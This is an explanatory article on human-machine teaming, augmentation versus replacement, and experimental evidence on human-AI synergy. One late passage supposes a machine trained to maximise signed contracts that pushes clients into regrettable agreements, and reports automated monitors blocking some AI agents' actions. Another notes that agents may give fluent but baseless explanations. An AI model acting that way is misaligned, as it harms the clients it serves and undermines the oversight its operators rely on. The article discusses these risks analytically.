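# Human-machine teaming and human augmentation: agency, responsibility and dependence

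## What augmentation, automation and teaming mean

Human-machine teaming is work in which people and machines pursue a shared goal, each depending on what the other does, with the machine acting partly on its own. A pilot who flies alongside uncrewed aircraft works this way, and on some accounts an office worker who hands half a project to an AI system does too. Human augmentation is broader and means that a person does better with a machine than without it. Both ideas go back to about 1960, when military needs drove much of the thinking, and have since spread to hospitals, factories and offices.

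Human-machine teaming and human augmentation matter because many people hope that machines will augment people rather than replace them. Critics raise three objections. People who work in such teams may lose agency, the capacity to act on their own reasons and bring about what they intend. The team may act without anyone properly answering for what it does. And people may come to depend on the machines, so that they cannot do without them, or can do so only with great difficulty. Both the hope and the objections depend on the meaning of a few words that people often use loosely.

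### The idea of symbiosis

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, is the classic statement of the hope that people and computers could work as partners. It opens with the fig tree, which only one species of wasp pollinates. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. Licklider wanted a partnership of that kind between people and computers, and wrote that none yet existed. His analogy already included dependence, which critics now hold against human-machine teams, though the tree and the wasp depend on each other.

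Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from J. D. North of the aircraft maker Boulton Paul, a person supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. The "humanly extended machine" results when engineers try to automate a whole system and fall short. People stay on to do whatever the engineers failed to automate, and they are there "more to help than to be helped". He had in mind the big computerised control centres of his day, but the description also fits someone who spends the day catching an AI system's errors because the company could not eliminate them.

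Licklider wanted symbiosis to help with problems that do not yet have a clear form. In 1960, programmers had to foresee every alternative, because a program halted when it reached one they had missed. This suited people who already knew exactly what to ask, but it was too slow for urgent decisions. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for 47 seconds of calculation and a 20-foot sheet of paper, by which time the battle is over.

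He looked for evidence that computers could help with thinking by watching himself work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept track of what he did in the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He hunted for information, plotted graphs and told an assistant how to plot graphs. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the figures comparable, and then saw what he needed within seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take. This is one man's diary, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also recorded only how he spent his hours, so we can't tell whether some of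 that plotting taught him things he would have missed if a machine had plotted the graphs for him.

Licklider's proposed division of labour follows from the diary. People would set the goals, supply the motivation, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which together are too common to ignore. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work that fills the time between decisions. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a secondary role. This split relies on what researchers now call complementarity, meaning that person and machine have different strengths and so could do better together than either could alone. Some parts of Licklider's list of strengths have held up better than others. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker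 in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) describes office workers who use AI for research, design, problem-solving and decision-making, much of which he had assigned to people.

Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people regard as its own business, and he was willing to concede thinking in the distant future to machines alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines could not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. He reckoned that left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human history. The founding argument for augmentation is therefore about an interim period, and anyone who claims that people will always have something to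 add needs a further argument.

Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the hope into a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and solve it. In his example, an architect sets a building into a hillside using a three-foot screen and a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The clerk redraws the excavation, shows the site from above, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

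Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: artifacts, language (the concepts and symbols a person thinks with), methodology and training. Computers fall under only the first. He hoped to improve the whole system of a trained person with these means, so an experiment that gives people an unfamiliar machine for an hour and measures the result tests only part of what he had in mind.

### Doing better with a machine

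Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person did before. The *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard (2003) gives nearly the same definition. The same act can be both automation and augmentation. When the clerk computes the glare from a window, it automates a calculation and augments an architect. Which term fits better depends largely on whether one looks at the calculation, the architect, or the firm, which may now need fewer architects.

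Saying that a machine augments a person is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because it means only that the two together do better than the person alone. The machine alone may do better still. Suppose a border officer compares travellers' faces with their passport photographs. In 1,000 comparisons, the officer alone gets 800 right and a face-matching program alone gets 950 right. (The figures are invented.) When the two work together, the program proposes "match" or "mismatch", and the officer may overrule it. The officer does so 90 times, correcting 20 of the program's mistakes and reversing 70 of its correct answers. Together they get 950 + 20 − 70 = 900 right. The program has augmented the officer by 100 correct answers, but the checkpoint would make 50 fewer mistakes with no officer at all. There may be reasons other than accuracy to keep one, such as having somebody who answers for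 a wrongful detention.

Synergy is the stronger claim: person and machine together do better than the person alone *and* better than the machine alone. Write *H* for the officer's score alone, *M* for the program's, *f* for the mistakes the officer fixes and *s* for the correct answers the officer spoils. The team's score is

*T* = *M* + *f* − *s*.

Augmentation requires only that *T* be greater than *H*. Synergy requires that *T* be greater than both *H* and *M*. When the machine is better than the person, this means that *f* > *s*, so the person must fix more than they spoil. Complementarity limits how high *T* can go. If the officer, judging alone, would be right in 40 of the 50 cases the program gets wrong, perfect overruling would bring the team to 990. But the officer would have to know which 40 those are, which is difficult for someone who is usually the worse judge. How often real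 pairs manage this is an empirical question.

Augmenting performance is different from augmenting the body, and either can happen without the other. Bodily augmentation changes or extends the body or brain with a device, such as an implant or an exoskeleton (a powered frame that a person wears). A spreadsheet improves an accountant's performance without changing the accountant's body. An exoskeleton that carries a soldier's pack extends the body, but if it slows the soldier's running, it worsens performance over open ground. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it, count as bodily augmentation when surgeons implant them. Licklider asked for shared computers, larger memories, better displays and speech recognition, although his hope of seeing brains and computers "coupled together very tightly" sounds like a description of an implant.

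### Levels of automation and the loop

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides and acts without regard to the person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a system can have different levels of automation for different parts of a job. They divided the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Satellite navigation in a car automates the first two stages almost completely, suggests a route at the third, and leaves the fourth to the driver.

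An operator sits at the screen of an air-defence missile battery. Radar detects aircraft, and a computer works out their course and speed and classifies them as friendly, hostile or unknown. Both stages are highly automated in all the settings below, which differ in who chooses the target and who fires.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Usual name |
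|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Displays the aircraft | Chooses a target and fires | No launch | Manual firing |
| 2 | Recommends a target, prepares the launch and waits | Approves or refuses | No launch | Human in the loop |
| 3 | Announces a launch and counts down | Can stop it | Launch | Human on the loop |
| 4 | Chooses a target and fires, with or without a report afterwards | Reads the report, if there is one | Launch | Human out of the loop |

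Settings 2 and 3 are one step apart on the ten-step scale and can use identical equipment, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure and doesn't respond, the system holds fire at setting 2 and fires at setting 3. Which failure is worse depends on whether the dot on the screen is an airliner or an incoming missile, so neither setting is safer in general.

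These names describe who has to act, but not how well the operator understands what is going on. "Out of the loop" also has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a committee report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the phrase for people who have lost track of an automated system while overseeing it. They are slower to notice that something has gone wrong and to work out what. An operator at setting 2 who approves every recommendation is in the loop in the first sense but may be out of it in the second. Whether such approval gives the operator meaningful control is a separate question.

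The scale itself has also misled people. Because it runs from human control to machine control, every gain for the machine looks like a loss for the person. The National Academies committee calls that reading inaccurate. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, and many photographers get closer to the picture they want as a result. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the levels more seriously than anyone had expected.

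### Teams and tools

None of the four settings determines whether the computer is a member of a team. The National Academies committee bases its test on research into human teams, whose members have separate roles, share a goal and depend on one another to reach it. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are not teammates because they have no roles of their own. Several people who report to the same officer but receive separate orders are not a team either. The committee holds that, to belong to a team, an AI system must be capable of interdependence and have some autonomy.

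Autonomy here is relative to a function. A person who may perform an action only on command has little autonomy for that action, while space hardware that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions has a great deal for that one purpose. Licklider had approached the same point through language, observing that people give computers a course to follow but give other people a goal. A machine that is given a goal and finds its own course has the kind of initiative that teamwork requires.

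Being a teammate takes much more than giving good answers, as one experiment described by the National Academies committee shows. A program filled one of the three positions in a crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages with its human crewmates in a restricted form of natural language, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know, which is a fault in a crewmate though not in a tool. They had to ask, and the crew took longer to deal with its targets. The people then picked up the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. When a program instead demonstrated good coordination, it subtly coached the others to do the same.

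Many researchers nonetheless think "teammate" is a misleading name for any machine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, traces the dispute to the field's founders. It attributes the idea of the machine as a teammate to Licklider and the idea of the machine as a tool to Engelbart, who demonstrated hypertext and the computer mouse in 1968. The founders' own words fit this division less neatly. Licklider compared working with the computer to working with "another engineer" but left the goals and the judging to people, and Engelbart named his computer after a human occupation.

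The committee sets out and then answers the case made by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or will leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers the terms supertools, tele-bots and active appliances because they make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object to "collaboration" and "co-workers" on similar grounds in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argue that collaborating means working with someone of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real peers and false ones. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, says in *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a human partner has feelings to consider, whereas with a machine only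 the answers matter.

The National Academies committee replies that armed forces have long worked with dogs, birds and sea mammals, and that nobody considers a search dog a colleague of equal rank. It argues that calling something a team doesn't imply equal abilities, responsibility or authority, and thinks the human should generally be in charge. It also advises against giving AI systems human-like features. This answers the argument from status fairly well, since that argument depends on "team" meaning "peers". It is a weaker answer to Shneiderman, who worries about how users will understand the word. The committee concedes that the AI systems of its day fell well short of being effective teammates, and defends the term partly as a standard to build towards, but a term that sets a standard for engineers can still mislead the people who buy the product.

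Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* describes the work of Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist who has evidence suggesting that the label "teammate" may make people less willing to work with an AI agent. She suspects that employees may take the label as a sign that their organisation is devaluing them. Workers also disagree about what they want from AI. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, asking 732 what they valued in a human co-worker and 802 what they valued in an AI. The second group was divided over whether AI should show warmth, take initiative or own outcomes. Initiative is half of the committee's test, so some of these workers in effect preferred a tool. All of those surveyed work for one technology company that sells AI, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

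AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, also complicate the idea of a team. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work assumed a machine with a bounded task and stable behaviour, which people would predict better the longer they worked with it. An agent can change its plan midway and give fluent explanations that have little basis, and it may behave differently next month because its maker has updated it. The paper is a theoretical commentary and reports no experiment of its own, but it exposes a tension in the National Academies committee's account. An agent has plenty of the initiative that the committee asks of a team member. However, the committee also judged that human-AI teams will outperform people or machines working alone only if the people can understand and predict the machine, and an agent may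 be harder to understand and predict than a much simpler program.

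## The argument that people will be augmented rather than replaced

The hope that machines will augment people rests on an argument with four premises:

1. People and machines have different strengths.
2. Together they therefore do better than either alone.
3. This will stay true as machines improve.
4. Firms, armies and states will choose the combination over the machine by itself.

The conclusion follows only if all four hold. A firm may automate a job that a person and a machine would do better together, because the machine alone is cheaper. If the pair outperforms the machine alone for only ten years, people keep their role for only about that long.

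Few writers hold the whole argument. Licklider accepted the first two premises but not the third, and the National Academies committee accepts the second only for machines that people can understand and predict. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues for augmentation but thinks that firms and governments currently favor replacement, so he treats the fourth premise as a goal for policy. People more often express the full version as a hope. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI system Claude, surveyed about 9,700 of its users on what they hoped the economy would look like in ten years. More than half hoped for some kind of augmentation, such as working with AI on things that feel meaningful. Just over half also wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs.

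The next two sections discuss the second and third premises, using evidence from experiments and the history of chess. The first and fourth premises are largely economic questions.

### Different strengths

Brynjolfsson points out that intelligence has many dimensions. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any person, and a chimpanzee has a better short-term memory. People can comfort a baby or pick the ripest blueberry, while machines can see X-rays and scan billions of web pages. The same is true within jobs. A program may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but an American database of occupations lists 26 other tasks for radiologists, such as comforting a worried patient. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task.

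The premise is true, and some version of it will probably stay true, since a machine built so differently from a brain is unlikely to end up with the same profile of abilities. Lists of what only people can do age badly, though. The 2018 count came before chatbots could write a competent letter or program. In Anthropic's survey, more than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Asked what AI would never manage, they most often named tasks that need judgment and knowledge of the situation. (These are frequent users of one product, and about 30% of them work in computing, so they may not be typical.)

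A person and a machine can have different strengths even if the machine is better at every task, because its lead may be wide at some tasks and narrow at others. According to the theory of comparative advantage, which economists first developed to explain trade between countries, that difference can be enough to give the person work.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose a law office has one machine and one person to draft contracts and take clients' calls, each available for ten hours a day. In an hour, the machine can draft 12 contracts or take 12 calls, and the person can draft one contract or take four calls. 40 calls come in each day. (The figures are invented.)

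| Who takes the calls | Contracts from the machine | Contracts from the person | Total contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| The person | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The machine is better at both tasks, but the office gets 30 more contracts by leaving the phone to the person. The office gives up one contract for each call the machine takes, but only a quarter of one for each call the person takes.

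This works because the machine has only ten hours. An hour of the person's calls frees 20 minutes of machine time, so the office will pay the person at most what those 20 minutes cost. If machine time costs $60 an hour, that is $20. If machines become plentiful and the price drops to $3, it is $1. Hiring the person still makes sense at some wage, but the theory does not guarantee that anyone can live on it.

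The drop is a little less bad than it looks, because the person can still afford as much legal work as before. When machine time costs $60, a machine-drafted contract costs $5, and the person's $20 buys four. When machine time costs $3, a contract costs 25 cents, and the person's $1 still buys four. Rent and food are the problem, because their prices may not have fallen.

### An economy in which machines can do everything

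Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, makes two assumptions. For every kind of work, some finite amount of computing can do it, and the total supply of computing grows without limit. If one unit of a certain kind of work takes α units of computing, the amount done is

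*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is the work people do and *Q* is the computing devoted to it.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work from "supplementary" work. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or the price of that work rises sharply. Bottleneck work likely includes producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Growth can continue without any more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts, customer support and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

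Restrepo explains why people can't keep a share of the bottleneck work to themselves, although comparative advantage seems to imply that they will. Suppose that machines produce all the energy and people handle all the deliveries. As computing expands, energy becomes abundant, but the number of people still limits deliveries, and this holds back the rest of the economy. The economy then gains by moving some computing into deliveries. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so machines end up in all of them. People may go on working there too, but growth no longer depends on them.

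Leaving supplementary work aside, total output then becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is now all the computing in the economy, *H* is people's work measured by the computing it saves, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Before this point, more machines could make each worker more valuable, because production needed both. Now their contributions simply add up. A worker earns *A* times the computing needed to replace them, just as the person in the law office earned the price of 20 minutes of machine time. People in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise automating them would pay. Labour's share of income is at most *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which shrinks towards zero as computing grows.

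Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages need not fall below their level before such machines existed. Any representative group of workers could in principle withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much to stay. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, workers in the zone would have to bid against the machine economy for it, which is the same problem the law-office worker has with rent. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because people own land just as they own their labour. The second reason is weak because a great many people own no land.

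Healthy total wages do not protect each worker either. If computing is the scarce factor, wages adjust gradually. If progress in algorithms sets the pace, a worker's pay drops suddenly when a machine learns the last task that only people with that skill could do. The model describes where an economy ends up under its assumptions, but not when. It shows that people could keep working, and even earn more on average, without the augmentation argument being right, because they would add no more than extra computing of the same value would.

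### Who would choose the combination

Even while people still improve the result, somebody has to decide to employ them. Brynjolfsson argues that people who are indispensable to production have the bargaining power to insist on a share of what it earns and a say in decisions. Once machines can do the same work, the owners no longer need those people. The state could still distribute the proceeds, but people living on those payments would have little leverage if the owners or the government changed their minds. Brynjolfsson calls this condition the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by how well they imitate people.

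He also thinks that augmentation creates more wealth. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited pots, tunics and bloodletting, but would still have lived far worse than people do today, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This is a good argument for inventing things but a weaker one for employing people, because machines might do the new work too.

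Brynjolfsson gives three reasons why automation attracts more effort than it should. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are possible. Managers can swap a machine into one task and measure the saving, whereas redesigning a business around people and machines is slow and uncertain. Governments also tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. These reasons apply even if the machine works no better than a team of people and machines would. Armed forces have their own reasons to automate, and Brynjolfsson cites a US admiral's prediction that aircraft carriers could one day hold more drones than crewed aircraft.

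The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor both see the direction of technology as a choice. Acemoglu has argued, with Restrepo, that some automation is only "so-so", meaning that it displaces workers but raises productivity too little to create much demand for labour elsewhere. According to *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Brynjolfsson would remedy this by steering development towards tools that help workers. For instance, tax breaks or research money might go to software that helps teachers tailor their lessons rather than software that replaces teachers. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor argues that AI could let people with less training do some of the work now reserved for doctors and lawyers. He compares them to nurse practitioners, who diagnose and prescribe without a medical degree.

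Steering technology towards augmentation requires somebody to tell which technologies augment people and which replace them. Brynjolfsson prefers broad tax and training measures to rules about particular technologies, and he concedes in a note that the distinction can be tricky in practice. For example, AI augments a nurse if it helps her take over part of a doctor's work, as Autor proposes, but the hospital may then hire fewer doctors.

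### What users and firms choose

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"), and as augmentation when the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, 52% of conversations in November 2025 were augmentation and 45% were automation. PPC Land reports that augmentation was 53% in February 2026.

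Firms that build Claude into their own software choose differently. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of this use as automation. Anthropic (2026) reported a sharp fall in that traffic the following February, though PPC Land attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified. How people work with Claude also depends heavily on the product. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, a blog post typically took 13 exchanges in the chat products but a single prompt in Claude Code, where Claude carries out long tasks by itself.

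The index measures how people use Claude and provides little evidence about who keeps a job. When someone tells Claude to translate a document and gets on with other work, Claude has augmented them in the ordinary sense, though Anthropic counts the exchange as automation. In the survey, which did cover expectations about jobs, users who delegated most were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. Yet over a third of all respondents gave a junior colleague more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

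### Augmenting one worker and replacing another

If ten architects each become twice as productive, their firm needs only five for the same amount of work. Whether it keeps all ten depends on whether clients want twice as many buildings at the new price. Sometimes demand grows more than productivity does. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. According to Fortune (2026), the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory expects AI to enlarge the economy in a similar way. Fortune objects that such adjustments take time, which rapid progress in AI may not allow, and that overall growth won't necessarily protect young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

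AI may also augment some workers by doing what their juniors used to do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's employees produced more code per person and closed more sales, and that individuals' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Meanwhile, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Around a third of machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder, explained in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does that part.

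These figures are shares, and Anthropic had tripled in size within a year while its technical hiring was still growing, so the number of junior hires fell by much less than two-thirds, if at all. An AI company may also be a poor guide to hiring at a bank or a hospital. Still, a senior engineer at Anthropic could truthfully report being augmented even if a graduate who would once have joined the team never received an offer.

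Payroll records show something similar on a much larger scale. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

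Firms were hiring fewer young people for these jobs, with no sign that they were dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's index to separate occupations where people mostly automate tasks with Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Youth employment fell in occupations where automation was common, while employment was flat or rising where collaboration was common, especially among older workers. This is the best evidence so far that the way people use AI matters for jobs, although it depends on how one company classifies conversations with its own product.

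There are serious doubts about whether AI caused the gap. Employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample. Education also accounts for much of the gap. Young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups. The difference shrank to 9 points once the researchers allowed for the share of workers in each occupation who had degrees, and to 8, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, once they also allowed for interest rates and remote work. Another explanation is that a general hiring slump hurts exposed occupations most, because more of their recruits start work at 22 or later.

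Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who call their findings descriptive rather than causal, reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and also appears in jobs that need no degree. They add that AI may have its effect through education, if it is best at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring. According to TechInformed, a March 2026 working paper by Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25. Mass replacement had not happened by mid-2026, but the slowdown for young workers looks real, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it.

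People who aren't replaced may still have a smaller role. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely without people, so people and machines still work together, but in a very different way from the one Licklider described, in which people formed the hypotheses.

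### Whether the machine shares the team's goals

In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the suggestion that human-machine teams make worries about advanced AI unnecessary. He agrees that such teams are desirable. But a team fails if its members pursue different objectives, so offering teams as the solution assumes that the machine already shares the people's objectives. Getting machines to share them is a problem that the economics leaves out and that Russell thinks AI research has yet to solve.

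The machine in the law office drafted contracts or took calls as the office required. If its makers had instead trained it to maximise the number of contracts signed, it might push clients into agreements they later regret, and a faster machine would do more damage. Human colleagues also have conflicting interests, which firms manage with contracts and supervision. That works as long as someone can follow what the colleague is doing, which becomes harder when agents work six hours for every hour a human works. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its agents' actions before they take effect. According to Mint, in August 2026 these monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or upwards of 20,000. Some of those were probably ordinary mistakes rather than conflicts of purpose, but a company that could assume its agents shared its goals would have less need to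 check them.

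## Synergy between people and machines

The second premise of the augmentation argument is that people and machines do better together than either does alone, because their strengths differ. Hundreds of experiments bear on this. In a typical one, people sort images or judge whether reviews are fake, some with a machine's advice and some without it. This comparison can show augmentation, meaning that people do better with the machine than without it. To show synergy, researchers must also measure how well the machine does alone, and most don't.

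### Two reviews of the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than generate text and images. Many had several conditions or measures, so there were 370 comparisons in all.

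These experiments scored performance on different scales. To combine them, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the usual spread between individual scores:

*g* = *J* × (*T* − *B*) / *s*

Here *T* is the team's average score, *B* is the average score of whatever the team is compared with, and *s* is the standard deviation. *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose people working alone average 70 marks out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and people working with a machine average 76.4. Without the correction, *g* is 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means the team did worse.

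The teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so the machines augmented the people. But they did worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

That average combines opposite effects, depending on whether the person or the machine was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the machine was better, which was the case in about twice as many comparisons, the pair did worse than the machine alone (*g* = −0.54). Results also varied by task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they chose between fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to do better when they created something open-ended, such as a text (0.19), although the second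 estimate came from only 34 comparisons and the gain could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore thought that generative AI might be a good place to look for synergy.

In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. It draws on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The teams scored 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the person or the AI working alone, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The second result rests on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, because so few researchers had tested the AI alone. It isn't clearly worse than the earlier review's result, since the margins of error overlap, but teams using much more versatile machines still showed no synergy on average.

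### What goes with better teamwork

In the 2026 data, dividing the labour so that person and machine handled different parts of the task was associated with larger gains over people alone and better results relative to whichever of the two was stronger. The 2024 review had only four comparisons of this kind, too few to settle the question. In one of them, a program learned both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than the person's and passed on the rest. The pair got 84% right, against 75% for the program alone and 67% for the person alone. Dividing the work doesn't guarantee success. When a program drafted summaries for people to edit, the results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

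In the 2024 review, it made no significant difference whether the machine explained its answers. In the 2026 review, explanations went with larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy. One possible reason is that explanations lead people to follow the machine more often without helping them spot its mistakes. That would raise their scores when the machine is the better judge, but never above the machine's own. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system, and explanations made them follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

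None of these patterns is proof of a cause. The researchers tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways. Results also vary so much between experiments that the averages are a poor way to predict the result in any particular hospital or office. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.

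Another weakness of the 2026 review is that AI agents did nearly all the reading. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra decided which papers qualified and copied out their numbers. A second agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The two models may still make the same mistakes, even though they come from different companies. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they describe this as a sanity check. It is somewhat reassuring that the 2024 review, which people compiled by hand from different experiments, reached much the same results.

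### Counting overrides

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the machine gave input and the person made the final decision. As with the border officer, the team's score is the machine's score, plus the machine's mistakes that the person fixes, minus the correct answers that the person changes to wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split in their results with two tasks from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. In one, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the other, they identified birds in photographs. Here are the results for 1,000 cases of each:

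| | Hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, correct | 730 | 730 |
| Person alone, correct | 550 | 810 |
| Team, correct | 690 | 900 |
| Team's gain over the person | +140 | +90 |
| Good overrides minus bad overrides | −40 | +170 |

The machine augmented people more on the review task than on the bird task, but only the bird task showed synergy. On the reviews, people changed 40 more of the machine's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The percentages give only this difference, so people may have corrected 60 answers and spoiled 100, or corrected 160 and spoiled 200. On the birds, they must have corrected at least 170 of the machine's 270 mistakes.

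Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Simple arithmetic is consistent with this. If the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's, then in every 1,000 reviews the person is right and the machine wrong in about 150 (55% of 270), and the machine is right and the person wrong in about 330 (45% of 730). A reviewer who disagrees with the machine is therefore wrong more than two times in three, and needs a special reason to overrule it. For the birds, the corresponding figures are about 220 and 140, so people who trust their own answer over the machine's will usually be right.

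The details of the experiment complicate this account. The "AI" was a mock-up that gave the right answer on 22 of 30 items, though participants were told it was 90% accurate. The team scores in the table come from people who saw both its answers and notices about its weak spots, for example that it was only 20% accurate on a certain kind of item. People who saw only its answers did not do significantly better overall than people with no machine. On two similar species of woodpecker they did worse, because they trusted answers they would have rejected on their own. To benefit from the machine, people had to know where it failed as well as be good at identifying birds.

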